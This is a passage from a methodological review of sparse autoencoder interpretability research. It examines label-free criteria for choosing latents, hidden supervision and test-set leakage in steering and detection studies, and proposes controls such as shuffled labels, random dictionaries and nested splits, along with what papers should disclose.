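For the third step, let $R(a,b)$ be the absolute similarity between coordinate $a$ of one model and coordinate $b$ of the other, measured over the same images. Using absolute values means that a reversed coordinate still counts as a match. The pair score is

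$$\frac{1}{n_1+n_2}\left[\sum_b \frac{\max_a R(a,b)^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)} + \sum_a \frac{\max_b R(a,b)^2}{\sum_b R(a,b)}\right]$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the coordinates that carry information about the image, and the outer sums cover only those. If two models have two coordinates each, with similarities of 0.9 to the right partner and 0.1 to the other, the score is 0.81. If all four similarities are 0.5, it is 0.25.

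Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, covering six methods, six settings, 50 seeds and three datasets. On the two datasets with full labels, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four labelled scores, or 0.60 when they also paired models across settings. This is nearly as high as the labelled scores' average correlation with each other, which was 0.67. Five comparisons per model were enough for a useful ranking. UDR also had a correlation of 0.8 with fairness on a later classification task, compared with 0.72 for the labelled scores. It can pick out good seeds as well as good settings, unlike choosing settings on one labelled dataset and transferring them to another, which Locatello and colleagues found unreliable.

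UDR has known weaknesses. It can't recognise a single good model among bad ones, because no other model resembles it. It also tends to favour models that find only some of the factors, since these models often separate the factors they do find more cleanly. For SAEs, there is also no evidence yet that good dictionaries resemble each other more than bad ones do. Two SAEs could split a broad concept into equally sensible but different sets of narrower latents, and UDR would penalise both.

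### The output score

Criteria for a whole SAE do not say which latent to steer with. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose testing what each latent does to the model's output. They first multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into word predictions, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. They then run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified. Among the 20 tokens, they take the one the model now ranks highest and compute

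$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. For any token with a substantial probability the bracket is close to 1, so the output score is roughly the rise in probability of the latent's most favoured word. One latent that favours "hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Another that fires on the word "primary" scored almost zero, and strong steering only made the model repeat "school".

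In a first test, dropping latents with low output scores roughly doubled how often the favoured tokens appeared in steered text, while dropping random latents made no significant difference. The test is a little circular, because the criterion and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. AxBench is a more independent test, because its ratings come from a language model. The table shows its steering scores for Gemma 2 9B.

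| Method | Concepts scored | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | All | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | Those that pass | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | Those that pass | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | Those that pass | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means, as published | All | 0.322 | 0.158 |
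| LoRA, as published | All | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as published | All | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. Some of that improvement came from the rerun, before any filtering. At layer 31, the rerun accounts for three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the rerun's higher score. Either could also have raised the baseline scores if the baselines had been rerun.

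The filter also changes which concepts are in the average. In AxBench each concept comes from the description of one latent, so dropping the latent drops the concept. Arad and colleagues copied the baselines' scores from the original paper, which averages over all the concepts, and did not recompute them for the concepts that passed the filter. They do not report how many passed. Suppose an SAE scores 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0 on four concepts and difference in means scores 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A filter that keeps only the first concept would raise the SAE's average from 0.30 to 0.80. The SAE would look far better than difference in means, whose published average is 0.35, even though difference in means scores higher on the remaining concept. The real filter favours latents tied to particular words, whose concepts are probably easier for every method.

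The output score predicts well which of an SAE's latents will steer. Testing whether it also helps find a latent for a concept chosen in advance would require a fixed list of concepts and several candidate latents for each. The score made only a modest difference for Jørgensen and Hansen's matched latents.

Arad and colleagues still tuned the steering strength for each concept, as AxBench had. For this they refer back to the rule from their first test, which divides the frequency of the favoured tokens by a measure of how unnatural the text is. If they applied the rule unchanged, this tuning needed no labels either. However, the only reason to prefer the cut-off of 0.1 to 0.01 is the judged score.

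### The change in token confidence

Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure that ignores which words a latent favours. They amplify the latent on a similar neutral prompt and record how much the model's confidence in its next token changes. With $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ as the $k$ highest probabilities,

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_{(i)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{amplified}} - C_k^{\text{normal}}$$

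They use $k = 1$. If the top token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C_1$ is −1.39. Latents with a large positive or negative $\Delta C_1$ become candidates for steering. The table gives their average steering scores across 30 SAEs per model.

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
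| Token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but that number is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Relative to the output score, the improvement is 41%, 37% and 13%. Token confidence did worse than the output score for three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design.

A bigger problem is that steering scores guided the selection. After ranking the latents, Wang and colleagues formed sets from each end of the ranking, ranging from a single latent to the top 20%. They measured how well each set steered and kept the best one for every SAE. By the definitions used here, this is test-set leakage. Individual latents' steering scores ranged from 0 to more than 1.3, so the best of several small sets would beat the average even if the ranking were random. They gave the output score sets of the same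 size, but apparently didn't pick its best set by steering score. Running the whole procedure on random rankings would show how much of the gain comes from picking the best set. The choice of $k$ matters less, since every value they tried beat the output score on the two models tested, though sometimes by only about 0.01.

The same study tested one more label-free criterion, the automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can describe a latent. Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of latents lowered steering scores by 35% on Gemma 2 2B and 19% on Gemma 2 9B, but raised them by 10% on Qwen.

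### Settings fixed on other concepts

A researcher can also use labels freely on one group of concepts, fix every setting, and apply the procedure unchanged to a second group. Each choice then has to be a rule, because a latent chosen for "baseball" is no use for "tax law". One such rule is "take the latent whose description best matches the concept's name, provided its output score is at least 0.1". Another could set steering strength to a fixed multiple of the latent's highest usual activation. For a new concept, the researcher then supplies only the name and uses labels only to compute the final score.

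Jørgensen and Hansen came close to this with their held-out forums, except that they chose a new strength for each latent. In the AxBench results, a cut-off of 0.1 was best at both layers, and each layer has its own concepts, so a researcher who had chosen it at layer 20 could have used it at layer 31 with no loss. But two layers of one model are a lenient test. Settings that suit topics such as sports and cookery may fail on deception, so the second group of concepts should differ from the first about as much as the concepts the researcher eventually wants to find do.

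This approach supports the claim that a method needs no labels for a new concept. This is weaker than claiming that the method uses no labels at all, but it is usually what matters to someone looking for unlabelled concepts.

### Can labels validate a label-free criterion?

Choosing without labels can give poor results if the criterion is poor, as it was for the parser ON-LSTM, so a criterion needs some evidence behind it. Researchers can first test it on artificial data, where they know the right answer without labelling anything. But the artificial features in *Sparse but Wrong* were all at right angles and simply added together, and the clear minimum they produced did not appear in layer 5 of Gemma. Researchers have therefore also tested criteria against labelled scores, which have sometimes shaped the criteria too.

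| Criterion | Labelled or judged scores used to test it | What those scores may also have influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder overlap | Probing on more than 100 tasks | Reading the elbow instead of the minimum |
| UDR | Four disentanglement scores | Which measure of similarity to use |
| Output score | AxBench ratings | The cut-off |
| Token confidence | AxBench-style ratings | $k$, and the set of latents for each SAE |

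There is a good case for allowing researchers to test a criterion against labels once. Learning whether it works gives them at most one bit of information, which is about the criterion in general rather than the concept they want to find. Any adjustment based on labelled scores is still supervision, but the labels come from other tasks, as in multi-distribution few-shot learning.

The argument fails if the researcher keeps revising the criterion, or reports its success on the same concepts used to adjust it, as happened with token confidence. Success on labelled concepts also doesn't establish that a criterion works for concepts unlike them. Duan and colleagues first validated UDR on two fully labelled sets of images, then used it to rank models trained on pictures of cars whose labels were too incomplete for the usual scores. The highly ranked models seemed to separate the factors better,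 but the researchers could check this only by looking at the pictures.

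## How should label use be controlled and reported?

Label-free criteria are not yet good enough to replace labels, so most SAE studies will probably keep using labels. Researchers can still make clear claims if they measure what the labels contributed and report enough detail for readers to check.

### Six controls

| Control | Procedure | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-label baseline | Train a probe, or take a difference in means, on every label that the SAE pipeline used | Hidden supervision |
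| Step-by-step ablation | Replace one label-using step with a rule that needs no labels, keep the rest, and score again | Hidden supervision, and the step it came from |
| Random-dictionary control | Run the same search on an SAE with random directions or firing patterns | Credit given to the learned dictionary for what the search achieved |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random, then rerun every step from selection to final score | Test-set leakage |
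| Nested splits | Do all selection and tuning inside the training data, then score on texts that no step has used | Test-set leakage, by preventing it |
| Equal tuning budget | Let every method try the same number of settings on the same validation data | A baseline that lost through neglect |

To build a matched-label baseline, a researcher counts every labelled text that influenced the choice of layer, SAE, latent, threshold or steering strength, then gives the baseline all of them, as in the second protocol of Shi and colleagues. The baseline should also receive the same tokens as the SAE detector. The "quiver of arrows" method also tests whether SAE probes add anything to the baselines already available.

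The case for equal tuning comes from general machine learning. In *REFORMS*, a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) ask how researchers trained and optimised their baselines, because a carelessly chosen baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Equal tuning is hard to define for SAEs. Searching 16,384 latents inside one SAE does the same job as fitting a probe's weights, so it should not count as 16,384 tuning attempts. Instead, each method should get the same number of attempts at the choices made around that search, such as layer, sparsity or penalty strength, and pooling over tokens. Zhao and colleagues tried 35 combinations of two settings that plain difference in means lacks. They could have balanced the comparison by fixing both settings beforehand, or by giving the plain method 35 attempts at something else,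 such as the layer.

### Removing one step at a time

An ablation is informative only if its two versions differ in a single step. Datta and Miranda Soberanis give a good example in their Parkinson's study, using a second dataset of 195 voice recordings from 32 people. They kept the classifier, class weights and number of folds the same, and changed only whether recordings of the same person could appear in both training and test data. The AUROC was 0.892 with this overlap allowed and 0.693 without it. Their experiment removed a source of leakage, but the same design can measure the effect of supervision.

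AxBench contains one such ablation, since its two SAE arms differ only in how the latent is chosen. A fuller version for an SAE detector would also fix the layer and the L0 without labels, one at a time, and would measure the effect of tuning, which SAE research has not yet done. It should include a run with every label-using step removed, because one step can compensate for the loss of another. With labels to guide the search, a researcher may find a good latent at almost any layer, so fixing the layer will seem to make no difference, even though it may matter a great deal when the latent is also chosen without labels. The researcher also has to choose the replacement rules before seeing any scores, because trying several and keeping the best one uses the labels again.

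For the random-dictionary control, Korznikov and colleagues recommend a short protocol:

1. Train all three of their partly random baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the SAE under test.
2. Score them on every measure that the paper uses to argue that its features are meaningful.
3. Repeat with several seeds where possible.
4. Compare the gaps measure by measure, without reducing them to a pass or a fail.

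When labels select the latent, the researcher must also repeat the search in each random dictionary, with the same labels and the same number of latents. A smaller random dictionary would offer fewer chances of a lucky match, making the trained SAE look better by comparison.

### Shuffled labels and other null tests

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that seemed to predict the emotional content. They had deliberately used a common analysis that did not correct for the number of voxels tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs the same kind of check, in which a researcher runs the whole method on a system where the proposed explanation cannot be true and compares the result with the one from the real system.

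Shuffling the labels is one way to build such a system. Let $T$ be the real score and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ the scores from $B$ shuffled runs. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 shuffled runs reaches the real score, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 runs are enough for the usual 5% threshold.

The average score on shuffled labels is a better indicator of leakage than the p-value. A pipeline without leakage should average an AUROC of 0.5 on shuffled labels. Suppose the shuffled runs average 0.80 and the real score is 0.95. The p-value will be small because the real labels carry information, but the leak that produced the 0.80 also inflates the 0.95.

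The test cannot reveal hidden supervision, because a latent chosen with 800 labels and scored on held-out texts will average 0.5 under shuffling whether or not the paper mentions those labels. It can also miss leakage from near-duplicates. If two versions of a text fall on opposite sides of the split, shuffling text by text usually gives them unrelated labels, which hides the leakage. If texts from the same template or source document share a label, they should therefore still share one after shuffling.

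Another null test compares the trained model with randomly initialised copies to check whether a result depends on training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes for the sentiment of film reviews on BERT, and every layer did much better than guessing. But the same probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT did well enough that no layer of the trained model was significantly better. A shuffled-label test would probably have passed these probes, because the activations do predict sentiment. The random copies show that much of this information is already in the words and remains after they pass through random layers, so the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that training taught the model to compute sentiment. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) treats both tests as a minimum, and an explanation fails if it still holds with random labels or random weights.

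A paper that reports a list of latents needs to control how many of them are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a method called knockoffs, which gives each latent a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the label. The method keeps a latent only if it beats its copy by a wide enough margin. Applied to 512 very active latents and a sentiment task in Pythia-70M, it kept 129 at a target false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of them could be false. The guarantee assumes that the copies are realistic, but Enkhbayar generates them from a normal distribution, which poorly matches latents that are usually zero. A weak but real latent can also fail the test, so the result does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of latents carry no signal for the task.

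### Nested splits when labels are few

The simplest nested split uses one part of the labelled data to rank latents, another to choose settings and a third to compute the final score. With few labels, cross-validation with five parts (folds), for example, makes better use of them, as long as the researcher repeats the entire search in each round without using the held-out fold.

The five searches may choose different latents, in which case the average score describes the search procedure rather than any one latent. Datta and Miranda Soberanis make this point about their gene measurements, so they also report how often each measurement was chosen. They selected a panel of 50 measurements in each of 15 folds. Only 19 measurements appeared in at least half of these panels, and only five in at least 80%. An SAE paper could also report how often each latent was chosen, because a latent chosen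 in all five folds is a much better candidate for interpretation than one chosen once.

Scores from different folds are not independent, because the training sets overlap. Datta and Miranda Soberanis use a standard correction that replaces the usual variance of the mean, $s^2/J$ for $J$ folds, with

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

With 200 texts and five folds, the bracketed term is 1/5 + 40/160 = 0.45 instead of 0.2, so the standard error is 1.5 times the naive estimate.

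### A supervised dictionary as a reference

A matched-label probe can be compared with an SAE only on detection. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a reference with the same form as an SAE, so researchers can run all the same tests on both.

Their task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model's behaviour depends on three attributes: the name that should come next (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). Makelov and colleagues approximate each activation as an average plus one vector per attribute:

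$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{S}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{Pos}=\text{IO first}}$$

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\left[a \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}\right] - \bar{a}$$

Each vector is the mean activation for one attribute value minus the overall mean, so this is a dictionary of differences in means. Like an SAE, it rebuilds an activation from an offset and a few active directions, but each direction has a fixed strength.

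To change "Mary" to "Mike", Makelov and colleagues subtract the supervised dictionary's vector for "Mary" and add its vector for "Mike". They then check whether the model predicts the same next word as when they insert the activation from a sentence that really contains "Mike". If it does, the test can be passed, so an SAE's failure is probably due to the SAE rather than the test. They call the supervised dictionary a "skyline", though an SAE could in principle exceed it, because people chose the dictionary's attributes and the strengths of its vectors cannot vary.

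Their first SAEs, which had the standard design and were trained on sentences from the task, preserved the information that the model needed but were markedly worse for editing. They then tried two newer designs, gated and TopK SAEs, and chose more carefully which SAEs to use for editing. The newer SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary when they were allowed to remove one latent and add one, as in a supervised edit. Too little work on an SAE can therefore make it look worse than it is, as can happen with a baseline.

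But that extra effort relied on knowledge of the task. For some SAEs, it meant choosing among four sparsity penalties and 14 training checkpoints by how close the edited activations came to target activations from sentences with known names. The TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents per activation, to match the three attributes. The most successful version also used the target activation to pick the latents for each edit. Picking them by their F1 score for the attribute instead made the edits less accurate. The experiment shows that training SAEs on the task's own sentences can produce directions nearly as useful as supervised ones, but finding those directions took a good deal of supervision.

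Makelov and colleagues also tested an SAE with a frozen random decoder as a control, and it was much worse at editing. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found that their frozen decoder came close to trained SAEs on probing but not on editing. The main drawback of a supervised dictionary is the work of identifying the right attributes, so the method has so far suited tasks built from templates.

### What existing checklists cover

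Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, the journal version of the survey described earlier, put the number of affected papers at 294 instead of 329 and sort leakage into eight types. Several apply directly to SAE work:

- Selecting features on training and test data together is what happens when someone ranks latents on a whole dataset before splitting it.
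- Duplicates and dependent samples correspond to texts from one template on both sides of the split.
- Illegitimate features are ones that would not be available or meaningful in real use. A question mark that appears only in harmless requests is a reasonable parallel.
- Sampling bias in the test set includes leaving out hard cases. In one autism study they cite, researchers dropped borderline diagnoses, which made prediction look easier. Dropping concepts for which the SAE has no good latent can have a similar effect.

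They turn these types of leakage into a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, in which authors must argue that each type is absent. REFORMS is broader, with 32 items agreed by 19 researchers. In its modelling section, authors report how they evaluated, selected and tuned their models and whether the baselines are appropriate. In its leakage section, they justify the claim that every step before the final score used only training data.

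Kapoor and colleagues exclude research on machine-learning methods from the scope of REFORMS, though they say parts of REFORMS may still help with such research. A paper that proposes a new SAE design would therefore be excluded. A paper that uses a latent's AUROC to argue that a language model represents deception fits their scope much better, because it makes a scientific claim and offers a model's performance as evidence.

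Both checklists are better at exposing leakage than hidden supervision. They were written mainly for openly supervised prediction, so neither includes a question about whether a method described as unsupervised used labels. A team could answer every leakage question truthfully and still call a label-selected latent an unsupervised discovery. Still, checklists can change habits. About half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 included code and data, and over 75% did after the organisers introduced a checklist in 2019.

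### What a paper should disclose

For an SAE study, these details would fill the gap:

- **Labels at each stage.** The paper should say which labelled texts influenced the SAE's training data, the layer, the sparsity, the latent, its sign, the threshold and the steering strength, and how many there were. Ratings by a language model count as labels here.
- **Candidates searched.** This is the number of latents multiplied by the number of SAEs, layers, pooling methods and signs that the search covered, including the ones that lost.
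- **Settings tried.** If someone tuned by hand, a rough account of the rounds is better than none.
- **Curators.** Readers need to know who chose or rejected latents, whether they had seen any scores, and what they knew about the data. The judges in SHIFT, for instance, knew that gender was the confound.
- **Baselines.** The paper should say whether each one had the same labels, tokens and tuning attempts.
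- **Near-ties.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits about equally well. If a dozen latents score within the margin of error, naming only the winner gives a false impression of precision.

Separating planned comparisons from later ones also helps. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) pre-registered its measures and main comparisons, and labelled any comparison designed after seeing results as exploratory. It also chose one training setting using pilot runs that were separate from the 13 seeds used for testing.

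### A worked example

Suppose a team has 200 labelled requests, half harmful and half harmless, and wants to know whether an SAE latent can detect harm. It has trained SAEs with 16,384 latents at five layers and four sparsity levels. The search covers

$$16{,}384 \times 5 \times 4 = 327{,}680 \text{ candidates}$$

and naming one of them takes about 18.3 bits. The team fixes two choices in advance: it takes each latent's highest value in the request, and it considers only latents that fire more on harmful requests. Allowing either sign would double the count.

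| Stage | Labelled requests | SAE detector | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the SAEs | 0 | 20 SAEs trained on general text | Not needed |
| Fitting | 80 | Best of 16,384 latents in each SAE, by AUROC | Weights fitted at five layers with four penalty strengths |
| Choosing settings | 40 | Best of the 20 finalists | Best of the 20 probes |
| Final score | 80 | One latent, scored once | One probe, scored once |
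| Naming the latent | 0 | Two people read its top 20 passages after the score is final | Not needed |

The probe uses the same pooling, taking its highest score over the tokens in each request. Both methods get 120 labels for development and 20 settings to choose from. Forty requests are few for comparing 20 finalists, so luck will influence which one is chosen. This may lower accuracy somewhat, but it cannot inflate the final score.

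Now suppose that the latent scores 0.86 and the probe 0.90. The paper could print:

> We trained the SAEs without labels, then used 120 labelled requests to choose one latent from 327,680 candidates (16,384 latents × five layers × four sparsity levels). On 80 other requests that influenced no choice, the latent had an AUROC of 0.86 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.94). A linear probe developed on the same 120 requests with the same number of settings had an AUROC of 0.90 (0.83 to 0.97) on those 80 requests.

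A second sentence would give the controls. It might say that choosing the layer, sparsity and latent without labels gave 0.69, the same search in an SAE with a random encoder gave 0.74, and 20 runs with shuffled labels averaged 0.50. Readers could then see that the labels mattered a great deal, that the trained dictionary added something, and that 80 test requests are too few to show whether the probe is really better.

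The split matters because the team searched so many latents. If the team had ranked all 327,680 latents on the 80 test requests, the best would have scored about 0.8 even if every latent were useless, assuming the latents are independent and rarely give two requests the same value.

### Costs and objections

Setting aside 80 of 200 labels for testing leaves only 120 for everything else, and the resulting intervals are still wide. Cross-validation uses every label for both selection and testing, but the team then picks its final latent by searching all 200, which leaves no unused labels to test that latent on. When labels are this scarce, searching less may be the easiest improvement. A team that fixes the layer and sparsity in advance no longer needs the 40 requests set aside for choosing settings and can use them for fitting or testing.

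Running random-dictionary controls takes computing time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, to train each SAE on Gemma 2 2B. At that rate, their three baselines would take 36 GPU-hours for one layer and sparsity level, and 720 for all 20 combinations in the example, though the example's SAEs are less than a quarter as wide and should train faster. Running the control only at the winning combination is a sensible way to save time, but it slightly favours the trained SAE because nobody chose the layer and sparsity to suit the random dictionaries.

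Some null tests need no training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests, for example, rotating the activations at random. To adapt this to SAEs, the researcher could rotate the stored activations before passing them to the trained encoder, so that its latents no longer line up with any directions the model uses. An ordinary linear probe, refitted after the rotation, would do as well as before. A drop in the best latent's score would therefore reflect the learned directions, although the firing thresholds might need resetting. Shuffling labels also takes little compute for detection, since the researcher can reuse stored activations, but it takes more for steering, because every shuffled run has to generate and rate new text.

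Another objection is that such strict rules would stifle exploration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, which seems right as long as that work presents its latents as hypotheses. Researchers can then search with any labels and any number of attempts, and leave the controls to whoever tests the hypotheses.

Public benchmarks are the hardest case because no single team controls, or even knows, how often others have used the test data. If a field reports the best of 100 SAEs on 1,000 test texts, Russo and Zou's bound limits the average inflation in accuracy to about 0.05, provided all 100 were fixed before any were tested on those texts. The inflation can be larger if teams build on each other's best SAEs. A team can at least report which benchmark guided the design of the SAE it downloaded, and base its main result on concepts that the benchmark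 does not include.

A more thorough remedy is to keep the test data from researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan note that in modelling competitions an impartial third party prepares the data, and participants don't see the test set until the competition ends. An SAE benchmark could work the same way, with private concepts that the organisers replace from time to time. The organisers would still have to ask each team which labels it used, since they couldn't learn that from a private test set.
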